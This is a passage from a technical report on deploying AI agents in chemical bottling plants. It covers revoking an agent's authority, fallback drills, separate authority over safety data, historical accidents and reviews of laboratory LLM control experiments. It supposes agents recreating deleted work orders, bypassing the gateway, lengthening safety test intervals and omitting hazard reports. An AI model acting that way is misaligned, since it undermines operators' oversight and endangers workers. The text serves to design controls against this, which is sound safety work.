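For the last three actions, approvers should be able to correct a request as well as accept or refuse it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such an option on Amazon's agent platform. It also cites measurements by Anthropic which suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt their agents more often. Plant operators could work similarly, leaving routine requests to the rules, watching the results and stepping in when something looks wrong. They would need a way to stop the agent quickly.

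### Revoking the agent's authority

Revocation means withdrawing an AI component's authority to act, including authority already granted to pending actions. It is complete when the gateway refuses every new request from the component, all its credentials have stopped working, and none of its pending actions can go ahead without a new decision by a person. Revocation does not undo changes that have already taken effect, so the plant has to review and reverse them separately.

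Suppose the shift planner discovers the mistake about the inlet pump at 14:10 and revokes the agent's authority. Six transport jobs are waiting in the WMS, and two robots are already moving. At 13:50, the agent also raised the tank's level setpoint from 3.00 to 3.40 m, in two permitted steps. The times below are assumed, and a real plant would have to measure its own.

| Step | Finished at | What happens | What is still in force |
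|---|---|---|---|
| Block new requests | 14:10:01 | The gateway refuses the agent's requests and empties its queue | The agent's credentials in other systems |
| Expire credentials | 14:10:30 | The login server disables the account, and every system rejects its access tokens | Jobs already in the WMS and CMMS |
| Stop pending jobs | 14:14 | The WMS cancels the six waiting jobs, the two robots finish their trips, and the CMMS puts the work order on hold | The setpoint, the schedule and the delivery date |
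| Restore setpoints | 14:20 | An operator checks the level and the current batch, then sets 3.00 m | The schedule and the delivery date |
| Enter fallback | 15:10 | The planner corrects the schedule and the delivery date and runs both by hand | Earlier mistakes that nobody has found yet |

If the planner had only disabled the agent's account, the six robots would still have set off. A technician would have taken a healthy pump apart, and the tank would have filled to 3.40 m. The setpoint would have returned to 3.00 m at 17:50 because of its four-hour limit, but nothing would have corrected the delivery date.

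Disabling the account may not stop new actions at once, because many systems check only an access token's signature and expiry time. If tokens last 15 minutes, one issued just before 14:10 works until almost 14:25. At 40 transport jobs an hour, the agent could send robots on ten more jobs in that time if it could reach the WMS without going through the gateway. The 30 seconds in the table applies if every system also checks a list of cancelled tokens.

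Blocking has to come first, because an agent that finds its work orders missing may create them again. Deleting all the agent's work orders could remove one for a bearing that is actually failing, so the CMMS should hold them for a technician to review. The moving robots finish their trips because a sudden stop could leave one in a fire exit. If the tank has already reached 3.40 m, the restored setpoint only closes the inlet, and the packaging line has to draw off the extra 0.8 m³. That takes 160 seconds at 0.005 m³/s, but if the line is stopped, the level won't fall.

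The planner knows of one mistake, but there may be others. If a faulty update to the agent's instructions took effect three days earlier, the log contains about 90 requests made since then, and checking them at two minutes each takes three hours. Restoring all the old values at once would be quicker but would also erase any correct changes planners have made since. Other software may also have used the agent's results, so CISA recommends an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them.

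The operators on shift should be able to revoke the agent's authority without asking a manager or the software's maker. CISA advises companies to specify in their contracts when they can disable AI features, and to keep that control with the operator. Revocation is simpler for a learned controller that only sets the inflow, since NE 194's switch-off logic can return the valve to the old PLC program within seconds. For the agent, it is often enough to revoke its right to act, and staff will hesitate less to do so if it can still read data and make suggestions.

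### When the fallback no longer works

CISA calls for failsafe mechanisms that return any process with AI to conventional automation or manual operation. It also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills needed when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues trace this problem to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described it as an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, although they have to take over in the rare and difficult cases. Much of the recent evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns programmers and chatbot users, and CISA gives no figures for how fast plant staff lose these skills, so a company has to find this out for itself.

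There may still be too few skilled staff to take over the agent's work. Suppose the agent handles twelve disruptions a day, each of which would take a planner an hour by telephone. Two planners working eight hours each could handle them. If the company has moved one of them to another job since introducing the agent, the remaining planner would fall four hours further behind every day.

The plant can also come to depend on the AI. Because the agent reschedules so quickly, managers may have cut the stock of finished pallets from five days' supply to one, so a day of lost production now delays customers' orders. The old PLC program may lack settings for a product introduced after the learned controller took over, and operators would then have to fill the tank by hand. If they let the level reach 3.80 m twice in the first week, the trip would have to act as many times that week as it normally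 does in twenty years.

Regular practice helps people keep their skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people perform their tasks without AI at set intervals and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. CISA suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors or their own senses. A technician with a handheld vibration meter could have found within minutes that the inlet pump was running normally.

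In a drill that tests the people and the plant together, the shift revokes the agent's authority on an ordinary working day and works without it. The trip and all other safety functions stay in service. Observers time each step of the revocation and measure the backlog at the end. Before the drill, they can place ten harmless test jobs in the four systems under the agent's identity, then count how many the team finds. If the team finds only seven, a real revocation would probably also leave some of the agent's jobs active.

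A drill has to last long enough to reveal the weakness it is testing for. A two-hour drill is long enough to time the revocation, but a planner who falls four hours behind each day will be only one hour behind when it ends, and low stocks may not run out until the second day. A drill in a quiet week also makes any fallback look better than it is. The company could start with announced drills of a few hours and later run one for two days during a busy period.

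If a shift can't keep up during a drill with the agent switched off, the company can train or hire people, rebuild its stocks or give some of the agent's tasks back to planners. Until a later drill succeeds, the company should assume it can't do without the agent and give the agent no further authority.

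## Harm that permitted actions can still cause

A shift can revoke an agent's authority only after someone has noticed a mistake. Until then, the plant depends on its safety functions and on the interface that checks requests. A designer could defend that arrangement with this argument:

1. Every serious hazard in the plant has a safety function.
2. Each safety function is independent of the agent.
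3. The agent cannot make a safety function less reliable.
4. Demands on each safety function stay within the rate its designers assumed.
5. Every action of the agent passes through an interface that checks it.

Therefore, a mistaken agent can cost the company production, but it cannot cause serious injury.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion is slightly too strong, because the tank's trip fails on about one demand in 114 even when everything is in order. The premises support only a weaker conclusion, that the agent leaves the risk of injury at the level the company has already accepted. That would still be very useful, because the company wouldn't need to know how often the agent is wrong. But each premise can fail while the agent does only what its permissions allow.

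### A later test and a fuller schedule

CISA lists optimising maintenance schedules as a use for language models and agents. Suppose the company therefore lets its agent set test intervals in the CMMS, which a more cautious company would not allow. The trip has passed ten yearly tests in a row, and each test stops filling for four hours, so the agent extends the interval to three years. Ten passes are only weak evidence that the trip fails as rarely as assumed. A trip with the assumed failure rate has an 84% chance of passing ten yearly tests, but one that fails three times as often still has a 59% chance.

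PFDavg is proportional to the test interval, so it rises to 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 26,280 / 2 ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻². The trip now fails on about one demand in 38, which lowers it from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

The agent also fits more batches into the schedule. In an invented example, the plant used to fill the tank 200 times a year, and the level reached 3.80 m in about one filling in 2,000, or 0.1 times a year. With the agent, the plant fills the tank 500 times a year, closer to the highest permitted setpoint and with more last-minute changes. The level now reaches 3.80 m in one filling in 500, which makes one demand a year. This increase can happen without any single request exceeding a limit.

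| Proof test | Demands per year | PFDavg | Overflows per year (demands × PFDavg) | One overflow in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 0.1 | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,100 years |
| Every three years | 0.1 | 2.6 × 10⁻² | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 380 years |
| Every year | 1 | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 110 years |
| Every three years | 1 | 2.6 × 10⁻² | 2.6 × 10⁻² | 38 years |

Multiplying three times the probability of failure by ten times the demands gives thirty times as many overflows, but this simple product is too high for the last row because demands there are so frequent. The trip has roughly 0.0175 hidden dangerous failures a year, and in about 68% of cases a demand would occur before the next three-yearly test revealed the failure. This gives 0.0175 × 0.68 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻² overflows a year, or one in 84 years, which is still about fourteen times as frequent as before.

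An engineer who inspected the safety controller would find nothing wrong with it. Nobody has changed the safety logic, the program's signature still matches the one on record, and the gauge and valve are the same as before.

Human planners also postpone tests, but a planner's misjudgment usually affects one plant at a time. If a company runs ten such plants and the same agent applies its new interval and schedule to all of them, the company can expect an overflow at one of them about every eight years, even on the more careful estimate, compared with about every 110 years before.

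### The Buncefield explosion

Before dawn on 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, England, and the vapour exploded. No AI was involved, but the tank had much the same protection as the example tank, and lost that protection through purchasing, maintenance and scheduling. The main official account of the causes is *Buncefield*, published by the COMAH Competent Authority, through which HSE and the Environment Agency jointly regulate sites with major accident hazards.

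Tank 912 could hold six million litres. A gauge showed its level in the control room and could set off three alarms at successively higher levels. An independent switch above those levels was meant to close the incoming pipelines by itself. The tank began to receive petrol at 18:50 on the Saturday evening. At 03:05 the gauge stuck, so the displayed level stopped rising while the tank kept filling. All three alarms used the same reading, so none sounded. The supervisors normally relied on the alarms when filling tanks, so they had no warning. The petrol rose to the switch, which did nothing, and at 05:37 it began to spill from vents in the roof.

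A vapour cloud spread in the still air until it was about 360 metres across. People outside the depot and waiting tanker drivers noticed it and alerted the staff. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which also started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by then. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, but it was early on a Sunday and the neighbouring industrial estate was relatively quiet.

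The switch had failed because its test lever was not padlocked in place. Technicians raised the lever to simulate a full tank, then returned it to the horizontal. The same model could also detect low levels, and technicians tested that function by lowering the lever. On a switch installed to detect high levels, lowering the lever disabled the switch. The padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the installation company, Motherwell Control Systems, apparently thought it was only there to prevent tampering and left it off. Without it, the lever could stay down or fall down after a test.

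Technicians tested this switch periodically. The PFDavg formula assumes that a test leaves the safety function in working order, but here a test could raise the probability of failure to 1. An agent that checked only whether tests took place on time would have found nothing wrong. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal, which is better than a reminder because it doesn't rely on anyone's memory.

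The mistake began when Motherwell ordered the switch without finding out enough about it, and the manufacturer did not ask what it was for. When the new switch arrived in 2004, the depot had a written procedure for assessing such replacements but did not use it.

The gauge should also have worried the managers. It had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, a rate of about 50 times a year. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called in Motherwell. They logged only some of these faults, and the operations manager didn't know how often they happened. Each time the gauge stuck during filling, the switch may have been the only automatic protection left.

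The depot also handled four times as much fuel as in the late 1960s, partly because it had taken over a neighbouring terminal's business in 2002. Storage space was so short that supervisors sometimes let the fuel level pass the "high" alarm, and occasionally the "high-high" alarm above it. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in one pipeline rose from 550 to 900 m³ an hour without the supervisors' knowledge.

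In the designer's terms, maintenance had made the safety function less reliable while commercial pressure increased the demands on it. Buncefield can't show how often an agent would cause either problem. An AI component might even have helped, for example by flagging that the contractor kept returning to the same gauge, although it would have missed the faults that nobody recorded. The COMAH Competent Authority mentions that later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level reading stayed still while the tank was filling. That remedy is simpler because it needs only a fixed rule.

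In its *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites*, the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board mainly emphasized keeping fuel inside the tank with high-integrity protection. A more reliable switch would help, but someone would still have to order the right model, install all of its parts and leave it working after each test.

### Hazards without a safety function

A documented safety function may not cover every way a hazard can arise. Before a fatal fire in 2022, a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, had identified overflows as a hazard in its analyses. But its safety systems and relief valves did not stop liquid from overflowing into the fuel gas system, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *US Chemical Safety Board issues final report into fatal 2022 fire* (2024).

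Other hazards have no safety function, because no sensor can detect them in time or because the danger arises elsewhere. Each of the agent's four business systems offers an example.

The agent is allowed to reorder jobs within a shift in the MES. Suppose the heavier version of the cleaning liquid is a concentrate for industrial customers, and the agent moves its filling job ahead of one for the household version. The MES loads the recipe for the concentrate, but the packaging line still has household labels. The trip does not activate because the tank never gets too full, and a customer burns her hands with the mislabelled concentrate. A simple rule could prevent this by letting the line start only if the product codes of the recipe, the tank's contents and the label roll are identical. Measuring the density before filling would also detect a tank whose contents are recorded incorrectly.

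A purchase made through the ERP system can cause an injury weeks later. For example, the agent might propose a cheaper gasket for a hose coupling, and a buyer might approve it because the size is right. The corrosive liquid in the hose could then slowly dissolve the gasket until the coupling fails and sprays a worker. The ERP system should accept only part numbers that an engineer has approved for that coupling, and the storekeeper should scan the part on arrival in case the supplier has sent something else.

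The WMS can bring together two pallets that are harmless apart. If the cleaning liquid is acidic and the warehouse also stores bleach, the agent might put both in one bay to save space. If they leaked and mixed, they would release chlorine gas. The WMS therefore needs a table of product classes that must never share a room, and it must reject any transport job that would break this rule.

A technician following a work order in the CMMS can open a pump that is still connected to power and full of pressurized liquid. Someone must first isolate the pump by cutting off and locking every source of energy and material. The agent might open the order for pump B when the shift has isolated pump A. The CMMS should release a job only when a valid permit to work names the same machine and all of that machine's isolation points are confirmed as locked. The technician should also put a personal padlock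 on the isolator and try to start the pump before touching it, because the records may be wrong.

A fatal fire at the Hickson & Welch chemical works in Castleford, also in England, followed work of this kind. Workers were cleaning sludge out of the base of a still (a vessel for separating liquids) that contained flammable vapours. HSE's *The fire at Hickson & Welch Limited, Castleford. 21st September 1992* lists the lack of a permit for the job and the failure to isolate the still's inlet beforehand among the failings. Nobody needed to defeat a safety function to cause the fire, because the job had started without these precautions.

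### How a storage rule can make things worse

Two months earlier, incompatible storage had caused a major fire at Allied Colloids in Bradford. HSE's *The fire at Allied Colloids Limited* (1993) traces it to kegs of the chemical AZDN on a top shelf next to a steam heating pipe. AZDN in kegs of that size can start to decompose by itself at 50 °C, and the pipe reached about 90 °C when the heating was on. Two or three kegs burst and scattered powder over the shelves below, which held bags of sodium persulphate. Persulphate is an oxidising agent, so it makes other substances burn more fiercely. The mixture ignited about 50 minutes later.

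The fire sent 33 people to hospital, mostly because of smoke. Nearly all of them were police officers or firefighters. About 2,000 residents had to stay indoors. HSE believes the burst kegs would probably not have led to anything worse if the company had stored AZDN away from oxidising agents.

The company had a table for separating dangerous substances, but the warehouse manager who drew it up had listed AZDN as an oxidising agent, although it is a flammable solid. HSE calls this a "crucial error". A WMS that applied the table as a deterministic storage rule would have sent every delivery of AZDN to the same room as the persulphate.

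A correct table would not have been enough either, because the warehouse kept its rack locations on cards and passed only the quantities to the main computer. The computer therefore could not have checked which materials were stored next to each other. In August 1991, an internal inspection recorded that the separation of hazardous materials was complete. By April 1992, however, a survey had found some of the incompatible storage, and staff made a few changes. The full report went out 11 days before the fire.

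The rules for the four business systems therefore need correct reference data, current information about the plant and software that enforces them. They also have no SIL, and few companies will know how often they fail. A plant that relies on one of these rules to prevent a death should test it as it would test a trip, for instance by requesting a forbidden storage job and checking that the WMS rejects it.

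### Records and omissions that bypass the checks

Safety functions are usually considered independent of the agent because they have separate hardware, programs and passwords, but technicians maintain them using documents that the agent may have selected. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes "Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels"* (2007) reports that an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. The liquid in one tower was normally about 2 metres deep but had risen to 48 metres without the operators knowing. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that the level transmitter was miscalibrated because its setting came from data sheets that had probably not been updated since 1975.

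The agent in the bottling plant could make such a mistake while preparing a work order. If it attaches the calibration sheet for the concentrate, a technician following the instructions may set the trip's pressure gauge for the wrong density, even though the agent has no connection to the gauge. A tank filling with the lighter liquid would then overflow before the trip acted, just as if the MES had supplied the wrong density.

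Spare parts can undermine independence in the same way. Two trip valves may look alike and differ only in whether a spring closes or opens them when air pressure fails. If the agent orders the wrong one, the unchanged safety program will still cut the current, but the valve will open fully instead of closing. An end-to-end test after installation would reveal the error, but a test of only the controller's output would not.

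Checking every request also doesn't prevent harm from requests that an agent fails to send. At Allied Colloids, the warehouse manager asked on 30 September 1991 for the heater in the AZDN store to be disconnected. An electrician only turned its thermostat to zero, and the order was given low priority. It was still outstanding when the fire broke out ten months later. If the bottling company let an agent sort its maintenance requests, the agent could cause the same delay without taking any forbidden action.

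An interface can limit such omissions only if someone has defined what must happen and by when. Each safety-related work order needs a mark that the agent can't remove, and a deadline after which the CMMS alerts a named engineer. This helps with known tasks, but if the agent reads a technician's note about a burning smell and doesn't open a work order, no deadline exists to trigger an alert. People therefore also need a way to report hazards that doesn't go through the agent.

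Free text is another gap. The gateway can check the machine number and date in a work order, but a sentence in the description such as "pump already isolated" reaches the technician unchecked. The plant can forbid the agent to write about isolation and print the status from the permit system next to the agent's text. Technicians would then have to learn to rely only on the permit system's status.

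### Losses other than injury

Even if the designer's argument succeeded completely, the company would still face "lost production", which can cover very different losses. At Buncefield, the walls meant to hold spilled fuel around the tanks leaked at their joints and where pipes passed through them. Fuel and firefighting chemicals reached an aquifer that supplies drinking water, although the supply was not affected. Courts ordered five companies to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. The Allied Colloids fire polluted rivers with contaminated firewater and caused £4.25 million of damage to the company's property.

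Preventing environmental damage often requires a separate safeguard. The tank's trip limits spills and the danger to workers, but it has no effect on rinse water. If the agent schedules tank cleaning while waste-water treatment is out of service, acid may flow into the river. A drain valve that closes when the water is too acidic would prevent this, whatever the agent schedules.

Quality failures can injure people outside the plant, as with the mislabelled concentrate. A disinfectant at a tenth of its proper strength would be dangerous to a hospital that relies on it, even though it wouldn't harm the workers who bottle it. Purely financial losses, such as those from a duplicate order for bottles, are easier to limit with spending caps and can often be reversed.

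The company should also keep injury separate from money when it sets the agent's goals. Assume that each test of the trip costs €6,000 in lost production and that cleaning up an overflow costs €500,000. Testing every three years instead of every year saves €4,000 a year. With demands still at 0.1 a year, it adds about 1.75 × 10⁻³ overflows a year, which cost €875 a year on average. A program that minimises these costs will postpone the test, because the calculation leaves out burns to workers. The company could add a price for injuries, but people will disagree about the figure, and a wrong probability would still lead to the wrong choice. A fixed maximum interval that the agent can't change is simpler and easier to defend.

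### Putting safety data under separate authority

The best response to the tank example is to treat the test interval as part of the safety function. Safety data are all the values and records that a safety function, or a rule protecting people, depends on. Separate authority means that neither the agent nor anyone whose account it uses can change safety data.

| Safety data | Who may change them | What the agent may still do |
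|---|---|---|
| Proof-test intervals, due dates and results | Safety engineer | Suggest a day before the deadline |
| Bypasses of safety functions | Shift supervisor, with a key | See which bypasses are active |
| Recipes, concentrations and label codes | Process engineer and quality manager | Schedule approved recipes |
| Product classes and segregation rules | Chemical safety specialist | Choose among the bays the rules allow |
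| Approved parts and calibration sheets for safety equipment | Safety engineer | Propose orders for approved parts |
| Isolation points and permits to work | Person who issues permits | Request a permit |

The master copy of safety data should be in a separate database, and the business systems should get read-only copies. Otherwise, an agent with broad rights in the CMMS could change a due date, and a PLC that blocks new batches after that date would use the wrong one. The database also needs a check that its copies are current. Before the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion, a level transmitter gave false readings because it had been calibrated from an outdated data sheet.

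Companies will want to adjust some of these values from experience. After Texas City, CSB's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion* recommended keeping a database of tests, inspections, repairs and completed work orders, and adjusting test intervals according to repair trends. An agent could do much of that analysis. However, an agent that needs approval only to lengthen intervals can still do harm by making tests too frequent. If each test requires an eight-hour bypass while the tank is in use, monthly tests disable the trip for 96 hours a year. Its average probability of failure would then be about 0.7 × 10⁻³ from hidden failures plus 11 × 10⁻³ from bypasses, or 11.7 × 10⁻³. With yearly tests, the total is 9.7 × 10⁻³. Each test could also leave the equipment in the wrong state, as at Buncefield, so the safety engineer should set both a minimum and a maximum interval.

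Keeping authority over safety separate doesn't make up for a lack of competence. Allied Colloids' warehouse manager sent his faulty table to the company's safety department for comments, but the mistake remained. Buncefield had a list of safety-critical parts, but the COMAH Competent Authority found it inaccurate and useless for maintenance. A second person should check each entry against the manufacturer's information or the equipment itself, without starting from the existing list.

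The category of safety data must also stay small. Almost any record could affect safety through some imaginable chain of events, and if the whole CMMS counted as safety data, the agent could no longer do anything useful there. A workable test is whether a wrong value could disable a safety function or expose someone to a serious hazard, with no later check to catch it. The date of a conveyor's routine oil change would not normally meet this test, so the agent could still manage it.

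### Measuring demands and analysing agent errors

Protecting the test interval doesn't stop the demand rate from rising. The safety controller should therefore count each time the level reaches 3.80 m and keep the total where the agent can't edit it. If the true rate is 0.1 demands a year, two demands in one year occur by chance in only about one year in 200, so a second demand within a year is strong evidence that the assumed rate is too low. But if the true rate is one a year, the second demand would take two years on average to occur, and the plant would run an overfull schedule until then.

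Less serious events give an earlier warning. The plant could count how often the level passes 3.50 m, the supervisor takes over from a learned controller, or a gauge sticks. If the level passes 3.50 m twelve times a month instead of four, an engineer can see the change within a month or two. The stuck gauge and ignored alarms at Buncefield were similar warnings. The COMAH Competent Authority believes a few fairly simple indicators would have alerted managers to the underlying problems.

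Someone also has to decide in advance what happens when a count is too high. The gateway could automatically return the agent to the old number of fillings until an engineer recalculates the overflow frequency. Without such a rule, staff at a busy plant will probably keep the more productive schedule while they investigate.

Hazard analysis can reveal some of these paths before the agent starts work. CISA advises plants to add the ways an AI system can fail, and the means of bypassing or replacing it, to their existing functional safety procedures. For every action the agent is allowed to request, a team could consider what happens if the agent omits it, does it too late, does it twice or applies it to the wrong machine. A late work order, for example, could leave a failing gauge in service, and a work order for the wrong machine could send a technician to a pump that is still running. The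 team then has to identify the safety function or fixed rule that prevents the injury, and add one if none exists.

Such an analysis should include people and paperwork as well as equipment. *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) models the depot as a set of control relationships that run from the tank through the supervisor and the defect log to the operations manager, and on to the contractors and the head office. In this model, a fault report that never reaches the manager is a broken feedback path, like a cut sensor wire. An agent that summarises defect reports would be part of the same path, so the team should ask what the manager would no longer learn if the agent left a report out.

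The team can assume that the agent will at some time do anything its permissions allow, as often as the interface accepts it, and that a new version of the model may be worse than the old one. It then doesn't need to estimate how often the agent will make each mistake, and the plant has to repeat the analysis when it changes the permissions but not every time it updates the model. For the tank, a limit of four fillings a week allows 208 a year. If ordinary control still lets the level reach 3.80 m in at most one filling in 2,000, that limit keeps demands at about 0.1 a year. The one-in-2,000 figure depends on the setpoint and on how abruptly the schedule changes, so both need limits too.

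## What experiments and deployments have shown

A company can analyse hazards without knowing how often agents are wrong if it assumes that its agent will misuse every permission, but it needs that figure to decide whether the agent is worth having. It also needs evidence that the barriers between the agent and the equipment hold. Published experiments provide a fair amount of evidence on agents' mistakes but much less on the barriers. Most took place in laboratories or simulations, and several used language models that are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models. The design of the checks around those models is more useful, because the same checks can be used with newer models.

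### Testing each proposal in a simulation

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) presents a control loop that checks every proposed change before it reaches the equipment. One agent monitors the plant and another proposes a change. A digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the equipment, predicts its effect, and a validation agent accepts or rejects it. If the validation agent rejects the change, another agent rewrites the instructions and the loop starts again. If the loop runs out of attempts, a conservative fallback or a human operator takes control.

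The first test of the loop used invented plants, each consisting only of numbered states and a list of permitted transitions. The model had to find a route from a fault state to normal operation. The test covered ten plant sizes, with 20 random plants of each size, and the largest plants had 25 states and 300 transitions. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini found a valid route every time within five corrections, while the small open model Llama 3.2 did so for only 30% of the largest plants. GPT-4o's first proposal was valid in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the plant's size.

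Checking routes was easy here because the list of transitions determines whether a route is valid. A textbook search algorithm would also have found the shortest route every time, in a fraction of a second. A real plant has no complete list of possible transitions, so the checker's reliability there is limited by the accuracy of its process model.

In their second experiment, Vyas and Mercangöz used two small laboratory heaters, with a fan blowing on one of them. The model had to set the heating power to keep the average temperature at a target. When GPT-3.5 controlled the real heaters, the average error was 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a conventional PID controller, which calculates its output from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. On a simulated copy of the heaters, the average error was 0.62 degrees with GPT-3.5, 0.21 with the PID controller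 and 0.82 with the newer GPT-4o. Vyas and Mercangöz describe the performance as similar to conventional control, which fits the results from the real heaters better than those from the simulation.

Each decision on the real heaters took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. At full inflow, the bottling plant's tank could go from its trip level to overflowing in less time. The heaters also kept running while the model worked, so its data were out of date by the time it answered. Vyas and Mercangöz blame this mismatch for extra rounds of correction. Their simulation avoided the problem because they paused it during each decision. The models were also weak at physics. In one comparison, a 30-second forecast was 3.3 degrees too high, although the correct calculation gave a rise of well under one degree.

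The check on heating power relied on a language model, so it was less independent than it looks in a diagram. The model was instructed to run a checking tool and pass on its true-or-false answer, but it could fail to relay even a correct answer accurately. The limit was 0.3 W per heater, which one line of ordinary code can enforce, so the plant's own software should run such a check directly.

Vyas and Mercangöz also report no use of the fallback. When the attempts ran out, the program applied the best action available, so a setting that had failed the checks could apparently still reach the heaters. That does no harm at 0.3 W. For the tank, the system has to go back to the old PLC program when the attempts run out.

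### Routine commands and exceptions

A digital twin can also serve as the agent's interface to the plant. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a University of Stuttgart dissertation, describes a twin that gives the agent a text description of the plant's state and a set of services it can call, such as reading a workpiece's radio tag or running a conveyor.

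The tests, first published in 2023 and 2024, used a small production plant in a laboratory. In one, the agents received 50 tasks in ordinary language, and 88% of their plans ran on the plant and achieved the objective. In another, Xia prepared 100 cases, each with a series of events and one correct next command. Judging by the percentages, about 68 were routine and about 32 were exceptions, such as missing parts or failed sensors. The table gives the share of correct commands before and after fine-tuning (further training on examples of correct commands).

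| Model | Routine, before | Exceptions, before | Routine, after | Exceptions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87% | 50% | 94% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 3% | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen2 7B | 63% | 69% | 97% | 97% |
| Mistral 7Bx8 | 34% | 19% | 61% | 9% |

Before the extra training, GPT-4o was right in 81% of all cases, but all its mistakes were on exceptions, which a buyer could not tell from the overall score. The routine cases followed written procedures, which a conventional PLC program can usually carry out, so the exceptions are the main reason to consider an agent.

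Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's score to 100%, but with only 32 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 9% at 95% confidence. Fine-tuning also made the Mistral model worse at handling exceptions. Xia adds that such training works only if the examples represent the situations the agent will meet. Examples of exceptions are hard to collect because they rarely appear in a plant's records.

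One of the wrong commands came after a conveyor failed to move forward. The correct response was to alert the supervisor, but the model issued a command to run the conveyor in reverse, with the explanation that this might clear a jam. Human raters gave that explanation three points out of five for plausibility. The command might have worked on an unattended conveyor, but it could have crushed the hand of a worker reaching in to free the jammed part. In the bottling plant, an interlock on the conveyor's guard has to keep the motor off in both directions while the guard is open, whatever command it receives.

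People watched the laboratory plant throughout these experiments and could step in, so the results don't show what a wrong command would have done on an unattended line. Xia writes that nobody has assessed the systems in unsupervised, safety-critical use, and recommends treating them as assistants whose output people can review and override.

### Machines that wrongly report success

*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of organising agents that operate machines directly. The comparison used a simulated laboratory line where six modules around a hexagonal conveyor put wooden blocks on plates, inspect the result and deliver it. Each module offers a few skills, such as "load" or "insert", as named methods, which a tool server presents to the language model as tools. The model receives each tool's name,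 description and input format, but not the machine's network address.

A separate program removes every tool that the agent has no valid use for at that moment. For example, the agent can't call for an inspection until a plate is in the inspection module. This resembles the acceptance step in NE 178, except that the agent can't make the request in the first place.

Köhle and colleagues tested three agent designs on nine challenges, running each challenge ten times per design, for 270 runs in total. In the first design, a single agent had all the tools. In the second, a central orchestrator ran the conveyor and directed six specialist agents. In the third, a peer-to-peer design, six agents sent messages to each other with no agent in charge. All three designs used Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, on one workstation. The single-agent and peer-to-peer designs each solved 84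 of their 90 runs, and the orchestrator design solved 78.

The six ordinary challenges, which included refilling a magazine and recycling a faulty product, produced one failure in 180 runs. The other three challenges contained a fault that no machine reported. The table shows how many of the ten runs each design solved.

| Hidden fault | Single agent | Orchestrator | Peer-to-peer |
|---|---|---|---|
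| One assembly module holds only defective blocks | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| An assembly module reports success but places no blocks | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| A conveyor section reports success but the plate stays where it is | 4 | 10 | 5 |

No design was best at everything. The orchestrator worked around the broken conveyor section every time, probably because routing was most of its job, but it did badly with the defective blocks. In the failed runs, it sent plates back and forth between assembly and inspection for about 17 minutes until time ran out. A limit on the number of requests per task would have stopped this loop much earlier. Its two successful runs took 258 and 292 tool calls, but someone who knew about the fault would have needed only 18. The extra calls used only computing time because this was a simulation, but on real machines each one would move something.

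Each challenge was also run only ten times. Even when all ten runs succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The table is good evidence that the designs fail in different ways, but a plant couldn't use it to estimate how often they fail.

Köhle and colleagues don't report how many actions their tool filter prevented, so its contribution is hard to judge. The filter removes impossible actions, so the agent doesn't waste attempts on them, but it has no rule against the many harmful actions that are possible, such as starting the conveyor while a technician is cleaning it.

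The filter also depends on an accurate record of where everything is. In the simulation, the software that moves the plates publishes their positions. When Köhle and colleagues left this record out of the single agent's prompts, the agent succeeded with the dead conveyor section twice instead of four times. A real plant would have to build the record from sensors. If the record relied on the conveyor's own success messages, it would show the plate at the next station, and the filter would offer tools for a plate that wasn't there.

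Köhle and colleagues suggest that agents could write a production program instead of running the machines live. The agents would test the program in simulation, and an engineer would approve it before it ran on real equipment.

### Agents that write the control program

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems*, had agents write and install the control program for a physical sorting workstation. A conveyor carries blocks past a camera to a small robot arm, which puts them into storage locations. One light sensor detects blocks at the camera and another at the robot. Three agents handled overall control, the robot and the camera. They used the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro on a remote server and could log in to a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer that ran the finished program. An operator supplied a file with the sorting rules, storage coordinates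 and operating constraints. ChatGPT passed this on to the control agent and handled the follow-up questions.

The language model runs before the sorting starts. Once the program is running, fixed logic controls when the conveyor stops and where each block goes, so a slow or unreachable language model can't delay a stop command. If the program uses AI, for instance to interpret images, the design calls for fixed rules on how long to wait for a result and what to do if it is late or invalid.

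The first program did not use the camera. It stopped the conveyor when a block reached the robot, had the robot place the block in one of three storage locations, and restarted the conveyor once the sensor was clear. If no location could take the block, the conveyor stayed off until the operator intervened, which happened at least once.

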